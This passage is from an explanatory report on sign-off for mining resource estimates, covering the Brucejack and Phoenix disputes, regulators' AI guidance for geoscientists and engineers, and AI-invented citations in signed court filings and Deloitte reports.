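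On 9 October 2013, before the milling was finished, Pretium announced that Strathcona had resigned. Strathcona's president, Graham Farquharson, said there were "no valid mineral resources" in the zone and called the company's statements about reserves and future production "erroneous and misleading". Snowden stood by its estimate. Mordant reports in *Pretium's stock slumps as gold sample consultant quits* that Pretium's chief executive described the dispute as a difference of opinion between two consulting groups. Pretium's shares fell by more than a quarter that day.

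The two firms disagreed partly about how to use the test, which matters a great deal when gold is patchy. Two hundred samples of 30 kilograms add up to six tonnes, or 0.06 per cent of the 10,000 tonnes of rock. As a crude example, suppose all the gold were in 2,000 equal lumps. The samples would contain 1.2 lumps on average. There would be a 30 per cent chance that they contained none, making the rock look barren, and a 12 per cent chance that they contained three or more, making it look at least two and a half times too rich. Crushing reduces this problem by breaking up the lumps, but milling all the rock avoids it.

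The mill produced 5,865 ounces from 10,302 tonnes, or 17.7 grams per tonne. Pretium had projected 4,000 ounces, and Mining Weekly's *Pretium stocks soar as it tops bulk sample target by 47%* (2013) reported that the result beat this target by 47 per cent. The result was good for Snowden but did not prove its model right. An error that large suggests that a few rich pockets could raise or lower the total substantially. The test also covered only about 0.07 per cent of the roughly 15 million tonnes of rock implied by the reported 6.6 million ounces at 13.6 grams per tonne. According to a company release reproduced by Geology for Investors, Pretium had engaged Snowden both to make the estimate and to sign off on the milling, so Snowden was partly checking its own work.

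Pretium built the mine, which was operating by September 2018. That counts against the most literal reading of Farquharson's statement, though a mine can operate with less gold than its owner promised. The grade remained in dispute. Viceroy Research's *Pretium Resources* (2018) alleged that the company's mining results were distorted and its shares probably worthless. Viceroy had bet on a fall in the share price, so its allegations need support from someone with less to gain.

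Stricter sign-off rules could not have settled this dispute, because both firms were willing to put their names to opposite opinions. But the duty to sign did help investors, who learned from Strathcona's public resignation that a well-informed expert had serious doubts. The weakness of this safeguard is that the company could continue with the consultancy that agreed with it. If each signer has a 30 per cent chance of accepting a doubtful estimate, a company that can approach three has a 66 per cent chance of finding at least one who will.

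### Why a second expert misses the same error

Asking another qualified person to review the work seems an obvious remedy. How much it helps depends on whether the second person misses different things from the first. A simple formula shows this:

chance that n reviewers all miss an error = c + (1 − c)qⁿ

Here c is the share of errors that every reviewer misses because they all have the same data, training or assumptions, and q is the chance that a reviewer misses any other error. If c is 10 per cent and q is one in nine, each reviewer working alone misses 20 per cent of errors.

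| Number of reviewers | Errors missed if reviewers are fully independent | Errors missed if they share a 10 per cent blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 11.1% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 10.1% |

Extra reviewers reduce only the second part of the formula, so the missed share never falls below c. At Boka the shared blind spot was the data. The Northern Miner's *Southwestern advances Boka to prefeasibility* reports that a 2005 study by the engineering firm Hatch, done before SRK's report, found about 5 million ounces there, mostly inferred. Paterson was already falsifying assays by then, so although two outside firms found millions of ounces, neither result was independent evidence that the gold existed.

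Signers may also share habits of judgement. In September 2025 Mark Burnett, a geologist at the consultancy AMC, asked an international meeting of code-writers whether the profession suffers from groupthink. His slides, *Mineral Resource Classification* (Burnett, 2025), reproduce Owusu and Dagdelen's count of the methods behind 45 resource classifications. The count only partly supports his suspicion. The most common combination of criteria appeared in just six of the 45, so the signers were not all using the same one.

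The kinds of criteria were much more alike. Signers used the number of samples near a block in 27 of the 45 cases, and most of the other criteria were the number of drill holes, their spacing or the distance to the nearest one. These all measure how much data there is, not whether the geologist has joined the holes correctly. As Burnett put it, "Boreholes every 100 metres does not tell you what lurks in between." SRK's 2016 report on Phoenix also used this type of rule, requiring an indicated block to have samples from at least three holes, spread around it and within a set range. The rule is reasonable if the shape of the gold zones is right, but the shape was the difficult part at Phoenix.

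Conditional simulation can test the assumption. A computer generates many versions of the deposit that all match the drill results but differ between the drill holes, and the spread of the totals shows how uncertain the estimate is. The method is more than 30 years old. At a workshop in Toronto in March 2026, Edson Ribeiro said that one reason few use it is that most Competent Persons have poor technical training. His slides, in COSMO's *Towards Probabilistic Mineral Resources and Reserves* (2026), extend the criticism to auditors of estimates. If he is right, an auditor will often be unable to run the test that the signer left out. Simulation also has limits, since all the versions can share the same mistaken geology.

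Cognitive bias probably adds to the problem. AusIMM's *Mineral Resource Estimation Conference 2025* (2025) included a paper by D. A. Sims on such bias in resource estimation. Bias can obviously enter when geologists draw the veins, because one who expects a continuous vein is likely to join two holes that another would leave apart. A reviewer then sees a plausible vein in the finished model and has to imagine a different one before objecting. The company could instead give the raw drill results to two geologists and compare their vein volumes before either has seen the other's work. That would reveal a personal bias, though two people with the same training might still draw the same wrong vein.

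Burnett also asked whether the industry should replace single-person sign-off with a "matrix model". Spreading responsibility across several people could help if they brought different expertise or collected different evidence, but several resource geologists using the same database would mostly repeat one another.

### Comparing the estimate with production

Gold from a mill is evidence that doesn't depend on the signer's assumptions. Mining companies call the comparison reconciliation. They take the blocks they have mined, look up how much gold the model predicted for them, and compare it with the gold recovered plus whatever the mill lost in its waste:

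reconciliation ratio = gold produced / gold predicted for the same blocks

At Brucejack the bulk sample's ratio was 5,865/4,000, or about 1.47, before allowing for losses in the mill. One result like this is weak evidence about the whole deposit, but repeated results are much stronger evidence. Suppose a mine's monthly ratio normally varies with a standard deviation of 0.2. A single month at 0.8 could easily be bad luck. But the standard error of a twelve-month average is only 0.2/√12, or 0.058, so an average of 0.8 would be about three and a half standard errors below 1. The model's estimates for the blocks mined so far would then almost certainly be too high.

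The ratio is easy to distort if the company doesn't compare the same blocks. A mine that processes its richest ore first will report high grades even if the model is poor. Boka's production record could have misled investors in this way. Before Southwestern arrived, a local operation had produced about 150 kilograms of gold a year there, from ore estimated at 5 to 10 grams per tonne. That made a resource averaging 3 grams per tonne look modest, although the small operation had presumably mined the richest ore.

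The other difficulty is that production tests a report late. It would have exposed the falsified assays at Boka, but only after someone had built a mine based on them, and comparing certificates was far cheaper. At Phoenix, mining did expose the error, after Rubicon had raised US$125 million. A bulk sample before construction is a compromise, and it is most useful if someone other than the company chooses where to dig. Without one, the signer's prediction may go untested for years, or forever if nobody builds the mine.

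## What professional bodies require of signers who use AI

It may take years of mining to show whether a signed estimate was right, so investors have to rely on the work the signer did before signing. Canada's professional regulators have started to set out what that work should include when the signer uses AI. They all hold the signer fully responsible for the result, but they differ on what the signer must test, record and disclose.

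### Newfoundland and Labrador's guideline

The most detailed rules come from Professional Engineers and Geoscientists Newfoundland and Labrador (PEGNL), which licenses both professions in the province. PEGNL's *Practice Guideline for the Use of AI in Professional Work* (2026) covers work including mineral investigations and automated reporting. Members who don't follow it could face discipline.

The evidence PEGNL requires from a member depends on the type of tool. For a model built by the member's own firm, such as one that estimates grades from the firm's drill data, the member must be able to show where the data came from, how they checked the data and outputs, and how a qualified professional reviewed the results. Developers of commercial language models seldom disclose their training data, so for these models the member must instead show that the vendor is reputable and publishes the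 model's limitations and known biases, and that the model suits the task. If the model looks up documents before it answers, the member must also list those documents and assess their quality. PEGNL expects more human review and independent verification for commercial models because people outside the vendor know so little about them.

A vendor's reputation says little about whether its model has joined two veins correctly, so nearly everything rests on that extra review.

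PEGNL members must also take reasonable steps to verify that a tool works, including testing it on problems with known answers in their own field and checking how its output changes when the inputs change. PEGNL sets no minimum number of tests. If a geologist gives a model 20 old drill logs, each with one known error, and it finds all 20, its true miss rate could still be as high as 14 per cent, because a model with that miss rate would find all 20 errors about one time in 20 (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05). The geologist would need about 300 tests without a miss to lower that limit to 1 per cent.

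The most important questions also rarely have known answers. A geologist can easily check whether a model copied an assay correctly, but has no known answer to check against when the question is whether the western half of a deposit deserves the indicated category. The nearest substitute is a deposit that a company has since mined, though a famous mine would be a poor choice because a commercial model may have learned the outcome from published reports. PEGNL accepts that fully verifying a language model may be impractical, and expects members to review the output independently before relying on it.

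The member must keep records of the tool and its version, what it contributed, and how they validated the results. If someone complains, PEGNL's complaints committee will consider these records as evidence. Recording the version matters because a vendor might well have withdrawn the model by the time a complaint is resolved. Peter George's case over the Cow Mountain estimate took almost three and a half years.

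The guideline requires reports that involved AI to include traceable references to the tools, their sources and the member's checks. Another part of the guideline limits disclosure to cases where AI materially influences the work, so it is unclear whether a signer must mention AI used only to tidy the grammar. It is clear, however, that a member facing discipline cannot use the software as a defence.

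Members must verify AI output independently, but the rule weakens this requirement by letting them use "traditional methods or professional judgment". A signer who recalculated the block grades would clearly comply, but one who read the draft carefully and found it plausible could argue that he had complied too.

### Guidance elsewhere in Canada

*Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Professional Practice* (2024), published by the regulator Engineers and Geoscientists BC, applies British Columbia's existing quality rules to AI tools that professionals get from outside suppliers. Ontario's engineering regulator has since adopted it as a guideline, but Ontario's geoscientists answer to a different regulator. In Ontario, the guideline therefore covers a mining engineer who signs for a reserve, but not the geologist who signs for the resource estimate on which the reserve is based.

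How much a professional must document depends on what the AI did. A professional who reviews a model's grammar changes may not need to document them. If a model generates results for a report, the professional must document its use as fully as if they had done the calculations themselves, and keep the records for at least ten years after the project ends. For high-risk work, a second professional must carry out an independent review.

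The advisory divides AI into two types. Static AI gives the same output for the same input, while dynamic AI changes as it learns and may need validation at every use. Commercial language models don't fit neatly into either type. Even if a vendor freezes a version, the model may produce two different drafts from the same drill data because its word selection is usually partly random, so a cautious signer would validate each draft.

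Under one British Columbia rule, which is stricter than anything in the PEGNL guideline, professionals should not rely on AI output for projects with safety or environmental risks unless they understand the reasoning behind it. Read literally, the rule would stop them from relying on language models for most decisions about a tailings dam. It probably would not cover a resource estimate that could cost investors their savings but endangers nobody.

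Alberta's approach is much simpler. APEGA's *Guidance for Registrants Regarding the Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2025) advises engineers and geoscientists to treat AI results like those from software, calculators or lookup tables. They must confirm that the results are accurate and appropriate, then validate and seal the finished work as usual. The comparison correctly leaves responsibility with the signer, but it understates how much checking AI results need. A calculator gives the same answer every time and a lookup table needs checking only once, while a model that has interpreted 50 drill holes sensibly can still get the next one badly wrong.

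Geoscientists Canada, the national organisation of geoscience regulators, gives longer advice in *Insights into the Usage of AI Tools for Professional Geoscientists* (2025), which is not a legal standard. It recommends deriving the AI's results, or a sample of them, by another means. In the invented gold deposit, a signer could recalculate some of the model's block grades by inverse distance. The document also warns that language models generate the "most likely", while explorers look for anomalies, the "least likely". At Busang the best clue was rounded gold that didn't belong in hard rock, and a model that writes what geologists usually write might omit or downplay such a detail.

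| | Newfoundland and Labrador | British Columbia | Alberta | National advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Problems with known answers | A range of test cases | Due diligence, with no set method | Derive some results another way |
| Records | Tool, version, role and checks | Make, version, inputs and outputs | Same as for other work | Data sources, methods and versions |
| Disclosure | In the report | No explicit requirement | General duty to advise clients or employers about new technologies | With the results, including assumptions and risks |

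Geoscientists Canada also wants AI results to be reproducible, but acknowledges that language model output generally isn't. It considered reasoning models (which work through a problem before answering) and agents (which carry out many steps on their own) not developed enough to include, though these are the systems most capable of drafting a whole technical report.

### Supervising a model like a junior

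This guidance adds to an older rule. Under Engineers and Geoscientists BC's *Guide to the Standard for the Authentication of Documents* (2023), professionals should generally seal only documents prepared by them or under their direct supervision. The seal is a "mark of reliance", which indicates that the opinions came from a professional whom a regulator holds to high standards, but it does not guarantee accuracy.

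A companion volume, the *Guide to the Standard for Direct Supervision* (2023), defines a subordinate as an "individual", so a model cannot be one. The AI advisory is consistent with this definition, because a supervisor whose junior uses AI must take as much care as if they had used the tool themselves. On this reading, a signer who prompts a model directly has prepared the document themselves, using software.

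That works for a spreadsheet but is less convincing for a model that determines where the vein goes, because the supervision rule exists to keep such decisions with a professional. A supervisor must follow the work throughout, so a final review alone does not count as supervision. Subordinates may not make professional decisions without approval, and the supervisor must have reviewed each decision and the reasons for it. Washington State has a similar test for engineers and surveyors. The Washington Administrative Code's *Providing direct supervision* requires the licensee to keep control of the decisions on which the findings and conclusions are based.

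If a junior geologist working on the invented deposit isn't sure whether two stretches of quartz belong to one vein, she can ask the signer, who looks at the core with her and shows her what to look for. An AI model is more likely to pick an answer and finish the report. Engineers and Geoscientists BC gives the example of an engineer who assumes there are no problems because his technologist hasn't raised any, and calls this unacceptable. The same assumption would be even less acceptable with an AI model, which may not flag uncertainty at all.

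Supervisors can also give experienced subordinates more freedom. A signer can do the same for a model that has performed well, but only until the vendor replaces it.

The signer could get much closer to real supervision by making the AI model stop at every important choice. It might first list the assays it proposes to exclude, then offer two shapes for the vein, then suggest a cap on high grades and a boundary between indicated and inferred material. At each stop, the signer would see how each option changed the estimated ounces, choose one and record why.

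| What supervision requires | Junior geologist | Model that stops for approval | Model that delivers a finished draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signer follows the work as it develops | Yes, through regular meetings | Yes, at each stop | No |
| Signer approves each important decision | Yes | Yes, if the stops cover them all | Only afterwards, if the signer notices it |
| Signer can examine the reasons | Yes | Partly, because the model's explanation may not describe how it chose | Partly, for the same reason |
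| Past performance justifies less supervision | Yes | Until the version or type of task changes | Until the version or type of task changes |

A model that stops for approval can therefore satisfy the purpose of the rule, if not its wording. British Columbia's procedure for sealing a document prepared by someone who isn't licensed there is a better fit for a finished draft. The professional who seals the document must review its inputs, assumptions and calculations in detail, and document that review. Engineers Canada, the national body for engineering regulators, expects the review of an outsider's document to be about as thorough as the work needed to prepare it. A signer who did this properly would lose much of the time the model had saved.

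### An engineer, a report and a set of plans

In the United States, the ethics board of the National Society of Professional Engineers has applied the same principles to a hypothetical case in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*. Engineer A used a language model to draft a report on groundwater contamination and an unfamiliar AI drafting tool to design changes to the site's infrastructure. The engineer checked the report's main facts against journal articles but gave the plans only a cursory review. The client then found that the plans had misaligned dimensions and lacked safety features that local regulations required.

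The board held that Engineer A had kept direction and control of the report but not of the plans. It compared using AI responsibly to giving an intern a problem, where the engineer should set guidelines and constraints, challenge the recommendations and understand the result before accepting it.

The ruling is harder to reconcile with the society's definition of responsible charge, under which reviewing a document after others have prepared it isn't enough. The best explanation is that Engineer A had been involved with the report from the start, having observed the site for more than a year, gathered the information and refined the prompts. A signer who first sees a model's draft when it is finished couldn't claim the same involvement. The board also knew how each document had turned out. It would have faced a harder case if the thorough review had missed a serious error.

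The board criticised Engineer A for uploading the client's private information to an open tool without permission. This would be at least as serious in mining, where unpublished assays can move a share price. The board was inconsistent about disclosure. It treated AI's contribution as significant enough to warrant credit in its discussion, but concluded that engineers have no duty to disclose AI use unless their contract requires it.

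State licensing boards can require more. In its *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services* (2025), North Carolina's board for engineers and surveyors requires detailed records, including the AI tool's inputs and outputs, as evidence of responsible charge.

These standards may not hold if model drafts become routine. According to Engineers Canada, the same ethics board once decided that a chief engineer could not seal work he had neither done nor reviewed in detail. Engineers objected because many worked that way, and the board later accepted checking "in some detail". Firms that save a lot of money with AI drafts will have a similar reason to push for lighter review.

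### What the mining codes say about AI

The mining codes were mostly written for people using ordinary software. The 2012 JORC Code's closest provision to a rule on AI is a checklist item under which signers describe the software and parameters of any computer-assisted estimation method they used. A reader can learn nearly everything about an inverse distance weighting calculation from that description, but can learn much less from a language model's name, version and prompt about why a draft treats two stretches of quartz as one vein.

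In March 2026, JORC had not yet settled how the next edition of the JORC Code would treat AI, and it had yet to send the provisional text out for final review. JORC had earlier planned to define what the Competent Person is responsible for in a public report, which suggests that using a model would not reduce the signer's responsibility.

The 2024 draft of the JORC Code proposed a Specialist role that was later abandoned. According to Mallesons' *Your guide to the 2024 Draft JORC Code*, a specialist would have needed at least five years' relevant experience and membership of a professional body that could discipline them. The signer would still have had to review the specialist's work critically. An AI model could not have qualified, however good its work, because no professional body can discipline it.

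Canadian securities regulators had no formal guidance on AI when they proposed to replace National Instrument 43-101. The proposal would still be useful because it would require a fuller account of data verification, so a signer who relied on an AI model to check the data would have to explain what that check involved.

In Europe, the reporting committee PERC has published a template for a comprehensive project report that companies can draw on for their public reports. The template has no legal force of its own. Its sections on competence and accountability don't mention AI, but they call for a Lead Competent Person who takes responsibility for the entire document (PERC, 2026). This person might notice that an AI model used one density in the geology section and another in the mine plan. The lead must also accept responsibility for earlier versions, including sections that nobody has updated.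 If an AI model drafted those sections under a previous signer, the new lead is responsible for the model's choices.

### A tool that stops before classification

Some developers have set their own limits on what AI does. *Time to Mine*, by Cuchierato, Noppé and Castilho, describes a data-management system that uses AI to screen a project's records for drill-hole depths that differ between tables, duplicate entries, inconsistent rock codes, and gaps or outliers in the quality control samples. It also checks whether a company has documents to support each item on a reporting checklist. It does not interpret the geology or assign resource categories, which remain the signer's job.

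This division makes sense because a signer can confirm most of what the tool finds. If it reports that a hole is listed as 180 metres deep in one table and 108 in another, someone can check the original log, but there is no such record to check a resource category against.

The developers report that the share of checklist items with supporting evidence at the first internal review rose from 50 to 75 per cent in pilot projects, and that the number of late revision cycles fell by about half. They call these figures indicative. The figures cover the whole system, including new data-management procedures, so they don't show how much the AI contributed.

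Screening has an obvious blind spot. It would have missed the false grades at Boka unless the AI also had the laboratory's own certificates.

Other developers want to automate much more. An abstract in a Geological Society conference volume proposes software that assembles a preliminary resource model in seconds, which a user then adjusts until it meets a qualified person's criteria. This could help a signer compare many interpretations quickly. But the signer would start from the first model, and the choices built into it may remain only because nobody thinks to change them.

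### Full responsibility and the moral crumple zone

The professional bodies give several reasons why using AI doesn't reduce the signer's responsibility. The professional chose to use the tool, and PEGNL holds that this choice doesn't transfer accountability to anyone else. Other people will rely on the answer because a professional gave it. Geoscientists Canada says that the ability to test an answer and understand how it was produced is fundamental to being a professional, and that a faulty tool doesn't reduce responsibility for a wrong answer. AI also cannot be an author or be held accountable for results. If signers could blame the software, investors might find that nobody with access to the data was responsible for the estimate.

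Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, has described how such arrangements can go wrong. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she argues that the people closest to an automated system can take the blame when it fails, even if they had little control over it, which protects the technology and the organisations behind it. The title refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. One of her examples is the Air France flight that crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots stalled the aircraft. They received much of the blame, although years of automation had left pilots with less practice at flying by hand.

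A signer could be disciplined for an error that the company or the AI vendor helped cause. The company chooses the model and sets the deadline, the vendor decides how the model works, and the signer receives a persuasive draft. If the estimate in that draft turns out to be badly wrong, a professional body can suspend the signer, but it usually has no power over the vendor. Alberta can discipline licensed professionals who develop faulty AI products in their practice, but many developers have no such licence.

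PEGNL also puts duties on firms, which must approve tools and workflows, audit their AI systems and train their staff. These duties make it harder for a firm to buy a model and leave the signer with all the blame, but they don't give the signer any more control over a particular draft.

Elish's argument doesn't excuse every signer who knew too little. John Archibald signed for a resource estimate he couldn't judge, but he could have called the consultant who made it. The argument is strongest for a signer who did everything that time and access allowed and had no realistic way to find the error.

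### When a signer can refuse

Professionals can refuse to sign. Under British Columbia's rules, they must seal only documents they are willing to accept responsibility for, and they should never seal a document automatically. If an employer insists, without a valid reason, that they seal another professional's document, Engineers and Geoscientists BC advises them to consider withdrawing and telling the regulator.

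A professional's freedom to withhold the seal has limits. A professional who has prepared a complete document can't withhold the seal to force a client to pay, and leaving it off doesn't remove responsibility for work already delivered. A signer with doubts about an AI-assisted report therefore has to raise them before handing it over.

The signer also needs a way to find out what they might refuse. They can object to the removal of three high assays if the model stopped to show it, but may see no reason to object if they receive only a fluent final draft. Lack of time to check the work is itself a good reason to refuse it. In an example from Engineers and Geoscientists BC, a senior geologist tells management that he can't supervise any more people, and the firm agrees to share out the work. Engineers Canada likewise doesn't accept a large number of subordinates as a defence for poor supervision.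 By the same reasoning, a signer should turn down model drafts that they have no time to examine.

Management is reasonable in that example, but a real employee who refuses to sign may lose a salary, while an independent consultant with many clients may lose only one fee. Refusing may also fail to protect investors if the company has another consultancy that agrees with it, as at Brucejack.

The reply holds for signers who could see and change the model's main decisions, had time to check them, and were in a position to refuse. If they sign, it is fair to blame them for errors that a proper check would have found. The reply is much weaker for an employee who gets a finished draft the day before the filing deadline. Even that employee might have had a choice earlier. The best time to refuse is before the work starts, when a signer can insist on access to the raw data, approval of each important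 decision and enough time to check, and can turn down the job if the company won't agree.

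## AI errors in signed court filings and consultancy reports

Lawyers have repeatedly signed AI-assisted filings that cited nonexistent court cases, even though a signer can refuse a draft they had no time to check. Judges publish their rulings on these filings, so there is an unusually good public record of what happens when a model drafts a document and a named person signs it. Consultancy firms have made similar mistakes in reports for governments, but it is less clear who, if anyone, signed those reports.

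### What a lawyer's signature certifies

In US federal courts, Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires at least one lawyer to sign every written filing, or the party if there is no lawyer. A judge must normally strike out an unsigned filing, according to the rule's wording in Counsel Stack's *Fed. R. Civ. P. 11*. By signing, the lawyer certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry and that, to the best of their knowledge, the filing has no improper purpose and its legal arguments have a proper basis, according to the summary in Florida Justice's *Fed. R. Civ. P. 11*.

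That is more than JORC's recommended consent form requires, because the signer does not have to state on the form whether they tested anything. But Rule 11 does not make the lawyer guarantee that the filing is right. Richmond (2025) observes in *The Deceptively Simple Rule 11 Signature Requirement* that lawyers often sign without considering what the act means.

English lawyers owe a similar duty to the court, and the High Court applied it to AI in *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025). Lawyers must not knowingly or recklessly mislead a judge, and solicitors remain accountable for work others do on their behalf. Anyone who uses AI for legal research must check the results against an authoritative source, such as the National Archives' database of judgments. Lawyers who rely on someone else's AI research have the same duty, as they would when relying on a trainee's work.

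### Ayinde v Haringey

Frederick Ayinde took Haringey council in London to court because it had not housed him while it reviewed his homelessness case. Haringey Law Centre represented him and hired Sarah Forey, a trainee barrister, who wrote and signed the grounds of his claim. She cited five cases that did not exist. The reference number she gave for one of them belonged to a real dispute over a charity's business rates. She also wrote that the council was legally required to house Ayinde during the review, although the law only allows it to.

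The council's solicitor discovered the fake cases when he tried to look them up. On 4 February 2025 he told the law centre that he couldn't find them, and two weeks later that they did not exist. The law centre asked Forey for copies several times and never received any. On 5 March it sent the council a reply she had drafted, which dismissed the mistakes as "cosmetic errors". Victor Amadigwe, the solicitor in charge, had approved the draft after asking for one edit, to change "me" and "I" to "we".

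In April a judge ordered Forey and the law centre to pay the council £2,000 each and referred the matter to their regulators. He rejected her explanation that she had copied a case from her own list of authorities. She denied using AI tools, though she later said she might have relied on AI-written summaries in search results without realising it. Neither court established where the fake cases came from.

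The High Court considered the case again in June and saw two possibilities. Either Forey had invented the citations deliberately, or she had used AI and falsely denied it. Both would be contempt of court, which carries up to two years in prison. The judges decided not to start contempt proceedings, partly because she was so junior and partly because of questions about how others had trained and supervised her. They referred her and Amadigwe to their regulators.

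The signature made it easy to find someone to blame. The first penalty came two months after the council's first letter, much sooner than in Peter George's mining case. But the signature did not prompt a check of the citations, although a search of the National Archives' website would have taken minutes. The law centre had never routinely checked barristers' citations, and it had not occurred to Amadigwe that a barrister would cite cases that did not exist.

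The same judgment covers an £89.4 million claim against Qatar National Bank in which the use of AI is not in doubt. The client, Hamad Al-Haroun, did the legal research himself, using AI tools among other sources. His solicitor, Abid Hussain, relied on the research in his own witness statement without checking it. The judge's assistant listed 45 citations, and 18 of the cases did not exist. One was a fake decision attributed to the judge dealing with the application. Like John Archibald, who signed for another consultant's resource estimate, Hussain had put his name to work he hadn't examined. The High Court referred him to his regulator but found no contempt, because he had not known the citations were false.

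### How many cases there are

The first well-known case was *Mata v. Avianca*, an injury claim against an airline. In June 2023 a New York judge, P. Kevin Castel, imposed a $5,000 penalty on two lawyers and their firm for a filing that contained at least six decisions invented by ChatGPT. When the other side could not find the decisions, the lawyers produced what they said were copies, which ChatGPT had also written. The programmer Simon Willison expected the publicity to deter other lawyers from making the same mistake, but two years later, in *AI Hallucination Cases*, Willison (2025) called that assumption naive.

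Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of court decisions about hallucinations, which are false statements that an AI model presents as fact. It listed 1,455 decisions on 17 May 2026. By late November it listed 2,334, according to Robert (2026) in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*. An analysis on Social Science Space of cases up to December 2025 found that invented citations were the most common error, and that misrepresented precedents and false quotations were also frequent.

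Most of the people in the database are not lawyers. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, downloaded the list on 12 October 2026 and counted 1,492 US entries. In 885 of them (59 per cent), the person responsible was representing themselves. These people sign their own filings but have no professional licence to lose. England looks similar. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026), a barrister's own collection, attributes 64 per cent of its entries to people representing themselves and 18 per cent to lawyers and law firms, though it includes cases in which AI use is only suspected.

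US entries involving a lawyer rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025, and 361 in about the first nine months of 2026. The punishment is usually modest.

| US entries that involve a lawyer, to 12 October 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| All | 587 |
| Recorded as leading to a professional sanction | 116 |
| With a sum of money to pay, including the other side's legal fees | 158 |
| With a sum of $5,000 or more | 69 |

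The median sum was $3,000 and the largest about $110,000. Judges also punish lawyers for how they respond after someone finds the error. In *Fletcher v. Experian*, a federal appeals court ordered a lawyer to pay $2,500 and said it would probably have been more lenient if she had been more forthcoming. In *Mata*, Castel found bad faith partly because the lawyers had made misleading statements to him. Lawyers who read these rulings learn to admit errors quickly, which helps the court but does not mean they learn to check their filings.

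### What the count can show

The database is good evidence that a signature doesn't reliably make a professional check even the easiest things. It can't be used to estimate how often signers fail to check, because nobody knows how many filings AI has helped to write. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* reports that researchers found signs of AI drafting in more than a third of the complaints they examined from Santa Clara County, California, in 2026, up from almost none in 2022. But one detector flagged anywhere from 10 to 98 per cent of the same complaints, depending on its settings.

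The number of cases in the database is the product of three quantities:

cases = AI-assisted filings × share with a false citation × share that a court catches and writes about

Suppose lawyers file 100,000 AI-assisted documents in one year, 1 per cent of them contain a false citation, and courts catch half of those, making 500 cases. If fines then lead lawyers to cut the error rate to 0.4 per cent, but AI-assisted filings rise to 500,000 and courts still catch half the errors, the number of cases will double to 1,000 even though the fines worked. Rising case numbers up to 2025 were therefore poor evidence that sanctions do not deter.

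Falling numbers are just as hard to interpret. Charlotin logged 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third, and only 117 in the fourth by late November. He told Robert that the main reason was better AI models and tools. Judges may also be less inclined to write about errors that no longer surprise them. Some of the fall will probably disappear as Charlotin finds more decisions. His list grew by 150 between 10 October and late November, but it had only 117 cases from the fourth quarter, so at least 33 of the additions seem to be decisions from earlier quarters.

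Charlotin doesn't think there are that many cases, all things considered, but the problem has not gone away, even among experienced lawyers. In November 2026, 17 months after the warning to the whole profession in the *Ayinde* judgment, two High Court judges in England criticised a senior crown prosecutor's explanation for citing an imaginary precedent, according to a Guardian report quoted in *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (guestposter, 2026). The newspaper understood that the reference came from an AI answer to an internet search.

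Courts probably catch a high share of fake cases because the other side gains by exposing them. Scientific papers also have named authors, but their readers have less reason to look up every reference. Yin (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimated that 146,932 of those from 2025 were invented. That is about one in 750 of all the references checked, so the share for 2025 alone is higher. Preprint sites and journals caught only a fraction of the invented references.

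### Deloitte's reports for two governments

In December 2024 Australia's employment department hired the consultancy Deloitte to review the system that penalises jobseekers who miss their obligations. Deloitte's final report, delivered in July 2025, cited two books that the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford never wrote and an article that does not appear to exist. It also gave the wrong title for a real article by Terry Carney. According to the complaint, the report used Carney's article to support a recommendation, although the article argued against strict conditions on welfare.

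A welfare academic noticed the errors and told a journalist, who contacted the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations on 22 August. Letters the department later released show that it had agreed to let Deloitte use AI to analyse computer code. Deloitte had also used AI to summarise a court case and to complete and format citations, and it accepted that this had probably contributed to the errors. The department complained that Deloitte had explained this to the finance ministry but not to its own client.

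The department asked Deloitte to refund the last instalment of the fee, A$97,587. Deloitte agreed to a partial refund, and taxpayers paid for the rest of the report. On 14 October Deloitte (2025) apologised in a letter from its Australian chief executive, Joanne Gorton, who accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". Neither her letter nor the department's correspondence identifies anyone who signed the report. The department blacked out the names of the Deloitte staff it dealt with.

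A similar problem occurred in Newfoundland and Labrador, which paid Deloitte's Canadian firm nearly C$1.6 million for a 526-page health workforce plan. The Independent's *Major N.L. healthcare report contains errors likely generated by A.I* describes at least four citations in the plan that were false or appeared to be. One was used to support a claim that paying nurses to stay saves money. Martha MacLeod, a supposed co-author of the cited work, said her team had never done such an analysis or had the financial data for one.

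The Independent's *Deloitte breaks silence on N.L. healthcare report* quotes a statement, with no person's name on it, in which the firm said it was "fully responsible for the quality of our work". Deloitte later said it had used AI only to support a small number of citations. The contract did not mention AI. In March 2026 the province was still considering whether to seek compensation and had begun to require bidders to declare their use of AI, according to The Canadian Press' *Newfoundland and Labrador overhauls procurement after report errors thought to be AI* (2026). A watchdog has since said it can't investigate Deloitte over the report (Brake, 2026, *Watchdog says it can’t investigate Deloitte over use of AI*).

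| Document | Who took responsibility | Who found the errors | Who paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ayinde's claim | Forey, who signed it | The council's solicitor | Forey and the law centre, £2,000 each |
| *Mata* filing | Two lawyers and their firm | The airline's lawyers and the judge | The lawyers and their firm, $5,000 |
| Australian welfare review | Deloitte, as a firm | An academic | Deloitte in part, taxpayers for the rest |
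| Newfoundland health plan | Deloitte, as a firm | Reporters | Taxpayers, as of March 2026 |

Deloitte's client can claim from a firm with money, but no Deloitte employee is publicly answerable for the report. The same is true when an outside firm signs a US mining report in its own name. An academic named Shepherd told paNOW that a civil servant who submitted work based on false evidence would at least receive a reprimand. Deloitte may have disciplined someone internally, but the public cannot tell.

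In both countries, Deloitte said that correcting the citations left its recommendations unchanged. Forey made much the same argument about her legal principles, and the High Court replied that this missed the point. The argument may be true of a single footnote, but if a recommendation is equally sound without its evidence, the client is entitled to ask what it was based on.

### A false citation and a wrong vein

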